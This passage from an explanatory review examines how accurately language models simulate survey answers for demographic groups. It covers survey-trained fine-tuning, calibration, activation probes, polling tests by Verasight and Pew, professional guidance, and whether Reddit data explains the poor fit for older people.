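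An even spread of answers has a distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the GSS. Llama-2-7B therefore did hardly better than guessing before training, and much better afterwards. Training cut the distance by 32 to 40 per cent on OpinionQA and by 39 to 42 per cent on the GSS. Suh and colleagues report a cut of up to 46 per cent on OpinionQA, but their averages for each model imply no more than 40.

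Robbani writes that this kind of training works less well on surveys it didn't include. Three of the four models have clearly higher raw distances on the GSS, but so does an even spread of answers. The trained Llama-2-7B's distance is 60 per cent of the even spread's on OpinionQA and 58 per cent on the GSS.

Most of the benefit depends on training on the whole distribution of each group's answers. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B only on each group's most common answer, its distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, not far below that of an even spread across the options. The amount of data matters less. A random quarter of the training set gave 72 to 78 per cent of the improvement, and the researchers extrapolate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times the full set to reach a distance of 0.07. The full set has about 61 questions from each of 53 Pew surveys, and Pew runs about 20 surveys a year,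 so collecting 25 times as much from Pew alone would take more than sixty years.

### Whether every group gains

To compare groups, Suh and colleagues measured how much of the avoidable error training removed:

$$I=\frac{d_{\text{prompt}}-d_{\text{trained}}}{d_{\text{prompt}}-d_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the typical distance between a group's survey results and those of a random resample of its respondents, so it is higher for small groups. With Llama-2-7B, training removed between 38 and 54 per cent of the gap for each of the 22 groups. The researchers attribute these similar gains to the dataset, which has the same number of examples for every group. The gains varied more with Llama-3-70B. Calculated from the published distances, they were 24 per cent for Hindus and 57 per cent for people earning under $30,000.

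Hindus and Muslims remained among the worst-matched groups. After training, Llama-3-70B's distance was 0.157 for Hindus and 0.144 for Muslims, against 0.084 for White respondents. Sampling error explains part of the gap, because its floor is 0.079 for Hindus and 0.089 for Muslims but only 0.012 for White respondents. If sampling error and model error add as squares, the model's own error would be about 0.14 for Hindus and 0.11 for Muslims, still higher than the 0.08 for White respondents.

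The training data contained no age groups, so age is a test of whether the method extends to groups the model never trained on. These are the results for Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA:

| Age | Prompt | Trained | Floor | Avoidable error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.023 | 55% |
| 30–49 | 0.151 | 0.093 | 0.014 | 42% |
| 50–64 | 0.154 | 0.101 | 0.014 | 38% |
| 65+ | 0.195 | 0.115 | 0.013 | 44% |

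Training brought the model much closer to people over 65, but they were the worst-matched age group before and after. The difference between the model's error for them and for the best-matched group halved, from 0.044 to 0.022, while the difference from the youngest group grew from 0.010 to 0.019. Sampling error can't explain why they rank last, because their floor (the error expected from sampling alone) is the lowest of the four age groups.

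Some of the improvement must be specific to the group named in the prompt. Suh and colleagues compared the model's answers for each group with the real answers of every other group, a check that was missing for OpinionGPT. Among real Americans, opinions differ more the further apart two groups are in education. The model's answers showed this pattern only after training, although the training data covered just two of the six education groups. The researchers found the same for age, so the trained model must have drawn on associations it had learned earlier, either with age itself or with related traits such as income.

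It is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning the opinions of specific groups. A model that learns how Americans in general tend to answer Pew's questions gets closer to every group's answers, including those of groups outside the training data. That would also produce similar gains across groups.

### New countries and cheap corrections

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on the answers of whole countries in two international surveys, also by adjusting the probability of each answer's first token. Their method beat the alternatives on countries, questions and an entire survey left out of training. But even the best models struggled, especially with new questions.

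New questions may be harder than new countries because a model trained on a question can use other countries' answers as a rough estimate for a new country. For a new question, it must estimate both the general level of opinion and how the country differs from it. If this explanation is right, the method is better suited to filling in a country that a survey missed than to predicting answers to a question nobody has asked.

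Outsiders can't train a model that they can reach only through a company's service. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting*, corrected a model's estimates without changing the model. They fitted a regression that predicts the real share of people choosing an option from the share the model estimated, applied it to each option and rescaled the results to add up to 100 per cent.

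Suppose the regression is $0.1+0.6x$, where $x$ is the share the model estimates for an answer. An estimate of 85/10/5/0 percent becomes 61/16/13/10. The correction makes an overconfident estimate more moderate without using any new information about the question.

Across 15 models and 92 questions, the correction raised the average score (one minus the Wasserstein distance) by 16.3 per cent. Five survey questions with known answers were often enough to fit the correction. The gain was largest where the uncorrected answers were worst. With the group named in the prompt, the average score of the five main models rose from 0.640 to 0.847 when they answered five times, and from 0.811 to 0.862 when they stated percentages.

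Some of this improvement seems not to come from the models. When no group was named, nine of the fifteen corrected results for the World Values Survey were exactly 0.803, even though they came from four models and three ways of asking. This is probably because the regression gave no weight to the model's estimates and assigned every option the same value, which produces an even spread across the options. The main results don't include a score for an even spread, so they don't show how often the correction did better than one.

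When prompts named no region, correction raised the five models' average score for the Middle East from 0.843 to 0.893 and for Central Africa from 0.697 to 0.811. It lowered the score for Western Europe slightly, from 0.863 to 0.857, and for Australia and New Zealand from 0.856 to 0.826. But without a named region, each model gave the same estimate for every region, both before and after correction. The gap between regions narrowed because this estimate moved closer to the regions it had fitted badly. For Claude 3.5, which already matched the Middle East well, correction lowered that region's score from 0.911 to 0.879.

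### Reading estimates from inside a model

If a simple adjustment can improve a model's answers so much, the model may contain information about opinions that its answers don't express, as some models do on sensitive questions about the Middle East. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026) looked for such information in the model's internal activity.

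A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict something from these numbers while the language model stays unchanged. Here the prompt named one of 22 American groups and asked a survey question, and the probe had to predict the group's answers:

$$\hat P(k)=\frac{e^{\theta_k\cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j\cdot x}}$$

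Here $x$ is the list of activations, and $\theta_k$ is the list of weights that the probe learns for answer *k* from real survey results. The language model produces its own answer in almost the same way, but with a fixed list of weights for each token in its vocabulary. These lists make up the unembedding, the model's last step.

According to Paper Notes' machine-written summary of *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, the probe's estimates for Llama-3.1-8B were 66 per cent closer to the survey results than the model's answers on questions with two options, and 52 per cent closer on questions with three. In an earlier abstract, the researchers reported an improvement of 50 to 59 per cent. In both versions, the probe did nearly as well as further training of the whole model, with less than a two-hundredth of the computation.

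The information appeared in the middle layers and was still present at the end, so Jahanparast and colleagues attribute the poor answers to the unembedding. Paper Notes reports that retraining only that step gave 75 to 78 per cent of the benefit of fuller training.

However, the probe also learns from the survey, since its training set contained hundreds of questions with real answers for every group. The researchers tested it on other questions, so it couldn't succeed by memorising, but it could still learn general patterns, such as how evenly Americans tend to split on Pew's questions. Leask and Al Moubayed warn that such probes can exploit misleading correlations and respond to more than the property they are meant to detect.

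A probe can produce a large percentage improvement without finding any information about the question or the group. Suppose a group splits 55/45 on a question and the model answers 90/10. The divergence is 0.406. A probe that always predicts 50/50 has a divergence of 0.005, an improvement of 99 per cent. Retraining the unembedding also uses survey answers, so it can't rule out this explanation. A better control would be to train the same kind of probe on inputs with no information about groups and measure how much of the improvement remains.

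### Identity information that doesn't reach the answer

Robbani made this kind of comparison with Mistral-7B. For identities that combined age and party, the model's own answers had an average distance of 0.300 from the survey, and a probe reduced this to 0.211. But averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question, which ignores who is answering, gave a distance of only 0.133.

The probe also failed to put the groups in the right order on individual questions. The correlation between its order and the real one was at most 0.07, although more than 0.8 was possible despite sampling error. The probe had gained mostly information about questions and very little about differences between groups. Making the model's answers less extreme hardly changed their distance (0.300 to 0.298), so overconfidence wasn't the main problem.

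Yet the model does encode information about the groups. Robbani compared how similar the model's activations were for each pair of groups with how similar the groups' real opinions were. In the parts of the model where the match was closest, the two correlated at up to about 0.6 for age and party and for education and income. The correlations were much weaker for race and religion. Some of the match comes from similar wording in the group labels, such as "Aged 30–49" and "Aged 50–64", but it remained after a correction for this in five of the six combinations of traits.

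As mentioned earlier, though, replacing the whole identity in the prompt barely changed the answers. Robbani calculated how much closer the model came to group B's real answers when the prompt named B instead of another group, A:

$$d_W(P_{m,A},P_B)-d_W(P_{m,B},P_B)\approx0.004$$

The total error was about 0.37, so naming the right group removed roughly 1 per cent of it. In one example, 18–29-year-olds and 50–64-year-olds differed by 11 percentage points in the survey but by only 1.7 points in the model's answers. The measure counts only movement towards the right group, so it would miss any other changes in the answers.

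A model can encode a trait without using it. Suppose its activations consist of two numbers. The first depends on the question and is 0.4. The second is −1 for a younger person and 1 for an older one. The model computes its output using weights of 1 and 0 for these numbers, while a probe uses weights of 1 and 0.5.

| Person in the prompt | Activations | Model: chance of "Yes" | Probe: chance of "Yes" |
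|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.4, −1 | 60% | 48% |
| Older | 0.4, 1 | 60% | 71% |

The model represents the person's age, but its output doesn't depend on it. The probe's weight of 0.5 comes from survey answers, so the probe may have learned from the survey that older people are more likely to say "Yes" and taken only the person's age from the model.

On real questions, older people are more likely to agree with some statements and less likely to agree with others, so a model has to combine the identity with the content of each question. If it stored the two without combining them, a probe of this simple form would shift older people's answers in the same direction every time. This could explain why Robbani found a good general map of the groups but almost no correct ordering on single questions.

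To test whether the identity information had any effect, Robbani copied activations from one group's prompt into another's. Of the six combinations of traits, only the combination of race and political ideology had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and the model's map of those groups was among the weakest. Jahanparast and colleagues had more success with similar changes. According to Paper Notes, switching features associated with low education to those of college graduates moved the output 94 per cent of the way to the model's own estimate for graduates. This doesn't show that the output came closer to the opinions of real graduates.

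The result from replacing identities applies to small models whose answers researchers read from the probabilities of answer letters. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B responded only slightly more, by 3.9 per cent of its error. But larger models can respond strongly to a named group, as GPT-5.4 did when it predicted Jordanians' views on religion. Sometimes they respond in the wrong direction, as GPT-5.6 Terra did with lonely older Italians. The more pressing problem for these larger models is which associations they use.

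### Agreement, disagreement and the worst-simulated groups

Most models that people use have been instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests and give answers people prefer. Hu and colleagues used SimBench to compare 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted the questions by the normalised entropy of people's answers, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when answers are spread evenly across the options.

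When people largely agreed, instruction tuning improved the match by up to 40 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models did better. A group that splits 80/15/4/1 has an entropy of 0.46, so an instruction-tuned model should usually match it better. The 40/30/20/10 split in the religion example has an entropy of 0.92, which favours a base model.

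The correlation between entropy and the benefit of instruction tuning was −0.942. This figure is based on averages for groups of questions, so individual questions will follow the pattern less closely. As with the overall scores, part of the difference could come from questioning the two kinds of model in different ways.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the different aims of the two kinds of training. Base models learn to predict everything that people write, so training penalises them for giving a common view too little probability. Training on human preferences rewards the best answer, which encourages a model to concentrate on one. They estimate that instruction tuning directly raised scores by 6.46 points, probably because the models followed the task better, and lowered them by 1.74 points by making answers less varied.

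Instruction tuning should therefore help most with groups whose members agree. OpinionQA's results fit this prediction. Its base models matched people over 65, whose answers were the least evenly spread, less well than the best-matched age group, but this gap was much smaller in OpenAI's feedback-trained models. The smaller gap is only weak evidence that those models have more information about older people.

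Training on survey data can undo much of the loss of variety in a chat model's answers. When prompted, the chat version of Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.308 on OpinionQA, far worse than if it had given every answer equal probability, because it put most of its probability on one answer letter. After Suh and colleagues trained it on SubPOP, its distance fell to 0.109, almost the same as the 0.106 of the base model trained the same way. The gap was larger on the GSS, where the trained chat model had a distance of 0.148 and the trained base model 0.121.

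Asking a model to reason for longer is a less promising way to bring out unused information. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned first, and o4-mini's rose only from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort.

Hu and colleagues also measured how much the scores of five leading models changed when the prompt asked about one group instead of the general population, on the same questions:

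| Groups defined by | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Urban or rural home | −3.17 |
| Employment | −3.03 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Marital status | −1.80 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

Groups differed most on the questions used, so the losses are probably larger than they would be on typical questions. Part of the ranking could come from models making too little use of the group in the prompt. If a model gives every group the same answers as the general population, its losses are largest where groups disagree most. Regular worshippers and people who never worship may be further apart on these questions than men and women are.

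The models could still simulate older people poorly despite the small loss for age. That loss is an average over all age groups, and it measures how much worse the models did on a group than on the whole population, whose answers they already reproduced imperfectly.

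## Simulated respondents in opinion polling

Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that only about 0.5 to 2 per cent of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them. A "digital twin" is a simulated respondent built from a profile of a person. Simulated respondents always answer, and they cost far less than human ones. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, who is in charge of survey methods there, explains that some companies now use "silicon sampling", which means asking a model what the public thinks instead of asking the public.

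Gallup announced in 2026 that it had begun researching whether simulated respondents could work for its business. Morris and colleagues report that other pollsters and survey companies launched similar research, and products, over the previous year. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion.

### How a group's error disappears from the national figure

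A national result is the average of the groups' results, weighted by their size, so its error is

$$E=\sum_s p_s e_s$$

where $p_s$ is group *s*'s share of the population and $e_s$ is the error for that group. Suppose people over 65 are 22 per cent of adults, and a simulation puts their support for a policy 12 points too low but gets everyone else right. The national figure is then too low by 0.22 × 12 = 2.6 points. A real poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so comparing the two national figures would probably not reveal a problem. If the simulation also put everyone else's support 3.4 points too high, the national figure would be exactly right.

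An agency planning services for older people would still be relying on a figure that is wrong by 12 points. Checking each group separately would usually expose the error, because a poll of 1,000 adults includes about 220 people over 65, and the margin of error for them is about 6.6 points.

### Verasight's tests

Verasight, the company behind the study by Morris and colleagues, sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated respondents fail. However, it publishes its prompts and its error on each question.

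Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes a first test in which GPT-4o-mini answered for 1,500 real respondents, based on a list of each person's traits. Its estimate of President Trump's approval was within about four points of the real result, but its errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

For the fourth test, published in June 2026, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best simulation they could. They drew 1,000 adults from US census data, then used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 real Verasight interviews to assign each adult a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a source of news. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to choose each answer to 16 questions.

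The average error was 1.8 points on voting intention for Congress and 2.1 on approval of Trump. Morris and colleagues consider this close to the error of a real poll of 1,000 people. That comparison is slightly generous, because if people split 40/55/5, a simple random sample of 1,000 misses each share by about 1 point on average, though weighting would raise that figure.

The simulation did much worse on less familiar questions. It missed by 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, by 11.0 on a choice between budget options, and by 12.8 on how much people had heard about the American strike in Venezuela, which took place after the model's training. The average miss over all 16 questions was 6.6 points.

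The prompt may have caused some of these errors. In it, the researchers told the model to give "don't know" a probability of 18 to 35 per cent on subjects such as statehood, budget details and third parties. Those subjects account for three of the five worst results. If real people said "don't know" more or less often than that, the instruction partly caused the errors.

The errors were larger within groups than for the whole population:

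| Group | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All adults | 6.6 |
| Education groups | 7.6 to 9.6 |
| Independents | 10.4 |
| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |

Errors by race and age were mostly in the high single digits. The simulation made Democrats too conservative and Republicans too liberal, which partly cancelled out in the national figures. If the three party groups were equal in size, their average error would be 12.0 points, so nearly half of it cancelled out.

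Morris and colleagues find it paradoxical that the simulation pulled both parties towards an even split but not Black voters or young people, who also lean heavily one way. This could be because they built the profiles using separate models to predict each person's party and past vote from demographic and geographic data. Suppose that in some part of the population half are Republicans who all voted for Trump and half are Democrats who all voted for Harris. If party and vote are assigned independently, a quarter of the simulated people will be Republicans who voted for Harris and another quarter Democrats who voted for Trump. Both parties will then look more moderate than they are. Race and age come straight from the census, so this error would have less effect on groups defined by them.

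The researchers attribute about 3.6 of the 6.6 points to these assigned traits and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. That subtraction assumes that the two errors simply add up. If they are independent, they combine as squares, and the language model's part is

$$\sqrt{6.6^2-3.6^2}\approx5.5$$

Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not bias. Having the model reason step by step about each person's profile helped more, cutting the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers less accurate, because the simulated people's responses all moved towards the national picture in the news summary.

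Stable results do not prove that simulated respondents are accurate. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran the same survey on meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with people and with three families of models. The simulated samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing people's.

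### A test on elections that had not happened

A model's training data may include the results of old surveys, so a fairer test uses an outcome that has not happened yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* used GPT-6 Sol to forecast 14 Senate races five weeks before the vote, with 1,000 simulated people per state.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
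|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Much of the difference comes from the lean. Without it, the typical errors would have been $\sqrt{8.3^2-5.7^2}\approx6.0$ points for the simulation and $\sqrt{6.4^2-3.8^2}\approx5.1$ for the polls. With only 14 races and preliminary returns, this is modest evidence that the polls were better and stronger evidence that simulation had not overtaken them.

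Verasight also compared the simulated groups with a large survey of voters. The simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right but understated their size. It did worst with young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

### Too alike within groups, too different between them

Pew's own experiment found the opposite error, with simulated respondents tending to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared polls of real people with simulated polls that used digital twins built from profile information. They also compared different models and tested questions about recent events and factual knowledge. They concluded that the simulations estimate public opinion poorly and are especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How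 well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the chapter of the report that describes the exaggerated group differences, adds that simulated respondents also tend to make some answers look nearly universal.

Verasight's third test shows both faults at once. GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions for 2,000 people, with an average error of 14.5 points. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* gives a breakdown for a question on how often it was easy to get health care in the past six months:

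| Group | People: always/usually/sometimes/never (%) | Simulation (%) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 27/47/15/11 | 0/37/63/0 | 0.48 |
| Aged 65 and over | 67/24/7/2 | 0/53/47/0 | 0.69 |
| Income under $50,000 | 40/33/17/10 | 0/0/100/0 | 0.83 |
| Income over $150,000 | 50/34/10/6 | 0/96/4/0 | 0.62 |

Two-thirds of real people over 65 said care was always easy to get, but no simulated person of any age did. A health planner using the simulation would have seen a large access problem among older people that real older people did not report. The simulation also greatly exaggerated the difference by income. Among real people, 73 per cent of the poorest group and 84 per cent of the richest said care was always or usually easy to get, compared with 0 and 96 per cent in the simulation.

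The distance was 0.48 in each of the three younger age groups, so people over 65 were clearly the worst simulated on this question. They were also the worst simulated on how often people take a break from digital devices (0.57, against 0.42 to 0.53). But they were the best simulated on the value of a university degree, because every simulated person called a degree "somewhat important" and half of the real respondents over 65 had chosen that answer, a larger share than in any other age group. Three questions are too few to rank the age groups by how well they were simulated.

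How researchers record a model's answers may explain why some tests exaggerate group differences and others shrink them. Suppose 55 per cent of rich people and 45 per cent of poor people agree with a statement, and a model gives exactly these probabilities. If researchers record only each simulated person's most likely answer, all the rich agree and none of the poor do, so the gap grows from 10 points to 100. If they average the probabilities, as Morris and colleagues did in the fourth test, the gap stays at 10. Nobody has tested whether this explains why the Pew and Verasight results conflict.

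Such distortions also affect research on why people hold their opinions. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer for respondents in an American election survey and fitted the same statistical models to the real and simulated answers. They found that 48 per cent of the coefficients, which measure how traits such as age are associated with opinions, differed significantly between the two sets. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that digital twins, which simulate individuals from richer profiles, capture some relative differences between people but not a specific person's judgments.

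### The argument that simulation misportrays groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that errors of this kind result from how language models learn, and that these errors particularly harm marginalised groups.

The first is about misportrayal. Most training text isn't labeled with its author's age, race or disability. When a prompt names an identity, the model therefore draws on text that mentions that identity, much of it written by outsiders. Its answer may reflect what others believe about the group instead of what members think. The personas that reversed the age gap in loneliness fit this description.

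The second step concerns flattening, where a model gives a single view for a group that holds many. This can happen because training rewards the model for likely answers. The health care question is an extreme example, and in the OpinionGPT study persona prompting narrowed the range of answers for every group. The three researchers connect both faults to a long history of others speaking for marginalised people and discounting what those people know from experience.

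The scope of the argument depends on whether the faults are inherent. Flattening does not seem to be, at least for known groups and familiar kinds of question, because training on survey percentages restored much of the missing variety. Misportrayal is harder to rule out as an inherent fault. Crowd workers estimated their own groups' answers no better than those of other groups, which suggests that belonging to a group does not guarantee accuracy about it. But estimating a group's answers is a different task from describing one's own life, which simulated respondents cannot do.

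Kennedy argues that polls give people a voice and that the point is to ask them, however well a model might imitate their answers. A simulated poll could match older people's opinions exactly and still deny them the chance to raise something nobody had thought to simulate. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* quotes a warning from two critics, Weatherby and Recht, that invented responses can influence public opinion instead of only reporting it.

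### Using simulations to choose questions

Supporters of a more limited use reply that researchers can use simulations to draft and test questions, then put the best ones to real people. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this use. The researchers registered their predictions before the human answers existed.

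Researchers simulated each of the 1,271 people who answered the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 new questions from the 2026 survey as each simulated person, before the survey went to 1,161 residents.

The researchers were interested in the order of the questions more than the exact figures. A question that almost everyone answers the same way wastes space, and so may one that does not separate the groups under study. They compared the predicted and real orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order:

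$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between question *i*'s predicted and real ranks, and $n$ is the number of questions. The last column shows how well one random half of the real respondents predicted the other half.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation | Half of the real sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
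| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

With 22 questions, a correlation of 0.71 means that a question's predicted rank was typically about five places off, compared with nine for a random order. Two simple statistical predictions from the 2025 answers reached only 0.22 and 0.19, so the model added information about the new questions. The poor result for ideology is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because conservatives and liberals differed so little on these mostly local subjects that even two halves of the real sample produced different orders.

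The simulation's failure to reproduce variance is more serious. The real ranking was very reliable, but the simulation mostly failed to reproduce it. Simulated people also agreed with each other too much, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for real residents. Further training on answers from an earlier wave raised the rank correlation to about 0.44 but left the variance too low.

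A simulation that ranks questions well can also be wrong about a particular question. The simulation predicted a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations between city and county residents in how long they kept their windows open, but the real difference was 0.41. A researcher who used the simulation to discard questions that don't separate groups might have dropped that one. If a simulation is worse at predicting how older people differ from others, researchers could drop questions that matter to older people before asking any of them. The main results compare residents by place, race, ideology and employment, but not by age, so they can't show how large that risk is.

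The test also covers only one part of pretesting, which is choosing among questions. Bafna and colleagues distinguish this from finding out how people understand the questions. The method also requires human work. Their simulated residents depended on an existing survey, and the interviews behind Verasight's fourth test would cost roughly $65,000 to $70,000.

### Professional guidance and the checking of groups

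Professional guidance sets a similar limit. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) commissioned a task force that included researchers from Gallup, Pew and the Census Bureau. Its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), places simulated responses among the higher-risk uses of AI. According to the report, the risks are particularly serious when researchers use simulated responses for anything beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work or exploratory checks. AAPOR's council accepted the report without necessarily endorsing every opinion in it.

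The guidance requires survey researchers to disclose which tasks they used AI for, how many human respondents took part, and how people validated and oversaw the work. It also warns against assuming that a model that does well at one task will do well at another, or that it will keep doing well. In Verasight's results, for example, success on presidential approval poorly predicted success on the federal budget. Rothschild and colleagues wrote the report for people who create surveys, not for companies that sell AI tools.

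Validation protects a group only if someone checks that group. Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Missing the Margins*, reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups, all available before December 2024. Most papers did report some results by group, but 20 per cent gave only overall performance. The share was higher among papers with favourable conclusions:

| Conclusion about representativeness | Share of the 211 papers | Of these, no results by group |
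|---|---|---|
| Representative | 29% | 30% |
| Partly representative | 34% | 19% |
| Not representative | 32% | 10% |

The remaining 5 per cent reached no conclusion. Among papers that found models representative by race, 47 per cent did not say which racial groups they studied, compared with 9 per cent of those that found them unrepresentative. More than a third of all papers did not define the population they were about.

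Sen and colleagues conclude that the field has an inflated view of how representative models are. The pattern fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the favourable papers also differ in kind. Some set out to reduce a model's bias and reported that their method worked. Fewer than a quarter of all the papers simulated people. The review's analysis of marginalised groups covers only race and gender, and leaves older people to future research.

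## Does training data explain the poorly represented groups?

In the first version of their paper, Williams and colleagues wrote that OpinionGPT represented groups such as Middle Easterners and older people less well, "potentially due to poor representation in the Reddit fine-tuning data". They did not test this explanation. They added elsewhere that Reddit's users tend to be young and write mainly in English.

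Read literally, the training-data explanation concerns only the forum posts that trained the adapters. A broader version would include thin coverage of a group at any stage of training, including in the text Phi-3 Mini first learned from and the human ratings used to train many chat models. Both versions predict a worse fit for groups with less text, or less typical text, and a better fit when a group gets more or better text. Only an experiment that changes the text can test the second prediction.

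### Counting the samples

For each adapter, the paper's appendices give the number of training samples and two indicators of problems in its answers. One is the order effect, which is how far the average answer moved, as a share of the scale, when the researchers reversed the answer options.

| Group | Training samples | Invalid answers | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germans | 11,000 | 7.0% | 0.17 |
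| Old people | 15,500 | 9.1% | 0.30 |
| Conservatives | 18,000 | 7.0% | 0.13 |
| Liberals | 20,000 | 14.4% | 0.14 |
| Americans | 20,000 | 9.6% | 0.17 |
| Latin Americans | 20,000 | 10.7% | 0.16 |
| Middle Easterners | 20,000 | 11.3% | 0.28 |
| Men | 20,000 | 5.5% | 0.25 |
| Women | 20,000 | 8.7% | 0.29 |
| People over 30 | 20,000 | 6.5% | 0.28 |

The Middle Eastern adapter had at least as many training samples as any other, so a shortage of samples can't explain the result for Middle Easterners. Germans had the fewest samples, but Williams and colleagues do not name them among the poorly represented groups. Seven of the ten totals are exactly 20,000, which looks like a limit that OpinionGPT's builders set, so the totals are weak evidence of how much each group writes on Reddit.

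Old people did have fewer samples than most groups, but the shortfall is small. When Suh and colleagues trained models on survey percentages, a random quarter of the data gave about three-quarters of the improvement. If each doubling of the data adds the same amount, it adds about an eighth of the full improvement. Having 15,500 samples instead of 20,000 would then cost

$$0.125\times\log_2\frac{20{,}000}{15{,}500}\approx0.05$$

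or 5 per cent of the improvement, against 11 per cent for Germans. Forum posts are not survey percentages, so this is only a rough guide.

Samples are also a poor measure of how many people an adapter learned from. If each author wrote *k* of the *n* posts, and posts by the same author have a correlation of *r*, the posts are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)r}$$

posts by different people. With 20 posts per author and a correlation of 0.5, 20,000 posts are worth about 1,900. The Middle Eastern adapter could have learned from fewer people than the German one despite having nearly twice as many samples, but the published totals don't include the number of authors.

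The choice of posts matters too. In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) trained an earlier version of the model, built on Meta's Llama 2, on the short English answers with the most upvotes from posts written between 2005 and 2022. If 60 per cent of a forum's readers hold one view, 40 per cent hold another, and everyone upvotes only the answers they agree with, answers that express the majority view get one and a half times as many votes. Selecting the top answers could then leave out the minority view altogether. But OpinionGPT's answers to the survey were usually too varied, so if upvotes did narrow the range of views in the training text, something else more than offset that effect.

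### Who posts on Reddit

Americans over 65 rarely use Reddit. Pew Research Center's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit* gives figures that match Pew's survey of early 2021, near the end of the period the posts came from. Reddit use was 36 per cent among adults under 30, 22 per cent from 30 to 49, 10 per cent from 50 to 64 and 3 per cent from 65. If people over 65 are 22 per cent of American adults, their share of Reddit's adult users was

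$$\frac{0.22\times0.03}{0.18}\approx0.04$$

where 0.18 is the share of all adults who used the site. By 2026, according to Pew Research Center, use had risen to 40 per cent in the youngest group and 6 per cent in the oldest.

These figures support the hypothesis less directly than they seem to. Each adapter learns only from its own group's forum, so a group that is scarce on Reddit can still supply 20,000 posts. In 2021, women were half as likely as men to use the site, yet the women's and men's adapters were trained on samples of equal size. How well an adapter reproduces a group's opinions depends on how closely the forum's writers resemble the whole group.

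OpinionGPT's "old people" were born in or before 1980, so in 2021 the youngest were about 40. If Americans in their forties within this group were 14 per cent of adults, those aged 50 to 64 were 24 per cent, and those over 65 were 22 per cent, then people over 65 would be 37 per cent of the group but, at Pew's usage rates, 11 per cent of its Reddit users. A forum for older people may attract more of the oldest users than this, and the survey's older respondents worldwide are probably younger on average than older Americans. Both would make the mismatch smaller.

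Even a mismatch of this size has a limited effect. If 20 percentage points separate people over 65 from the rest of the group on a yes/no question, giving them a weight of 11 instead of 37 per cent shifts the group's answer by

$$(0.37-0.11)\times20\approx5\ \text{points}$$

or a distance of 0.05. OpinionGPT's average dissimilarity was 0.198, so the age mix could explain only a modest part of the total error. It could still explain why old people fit worse than other groups, if that difference was small.

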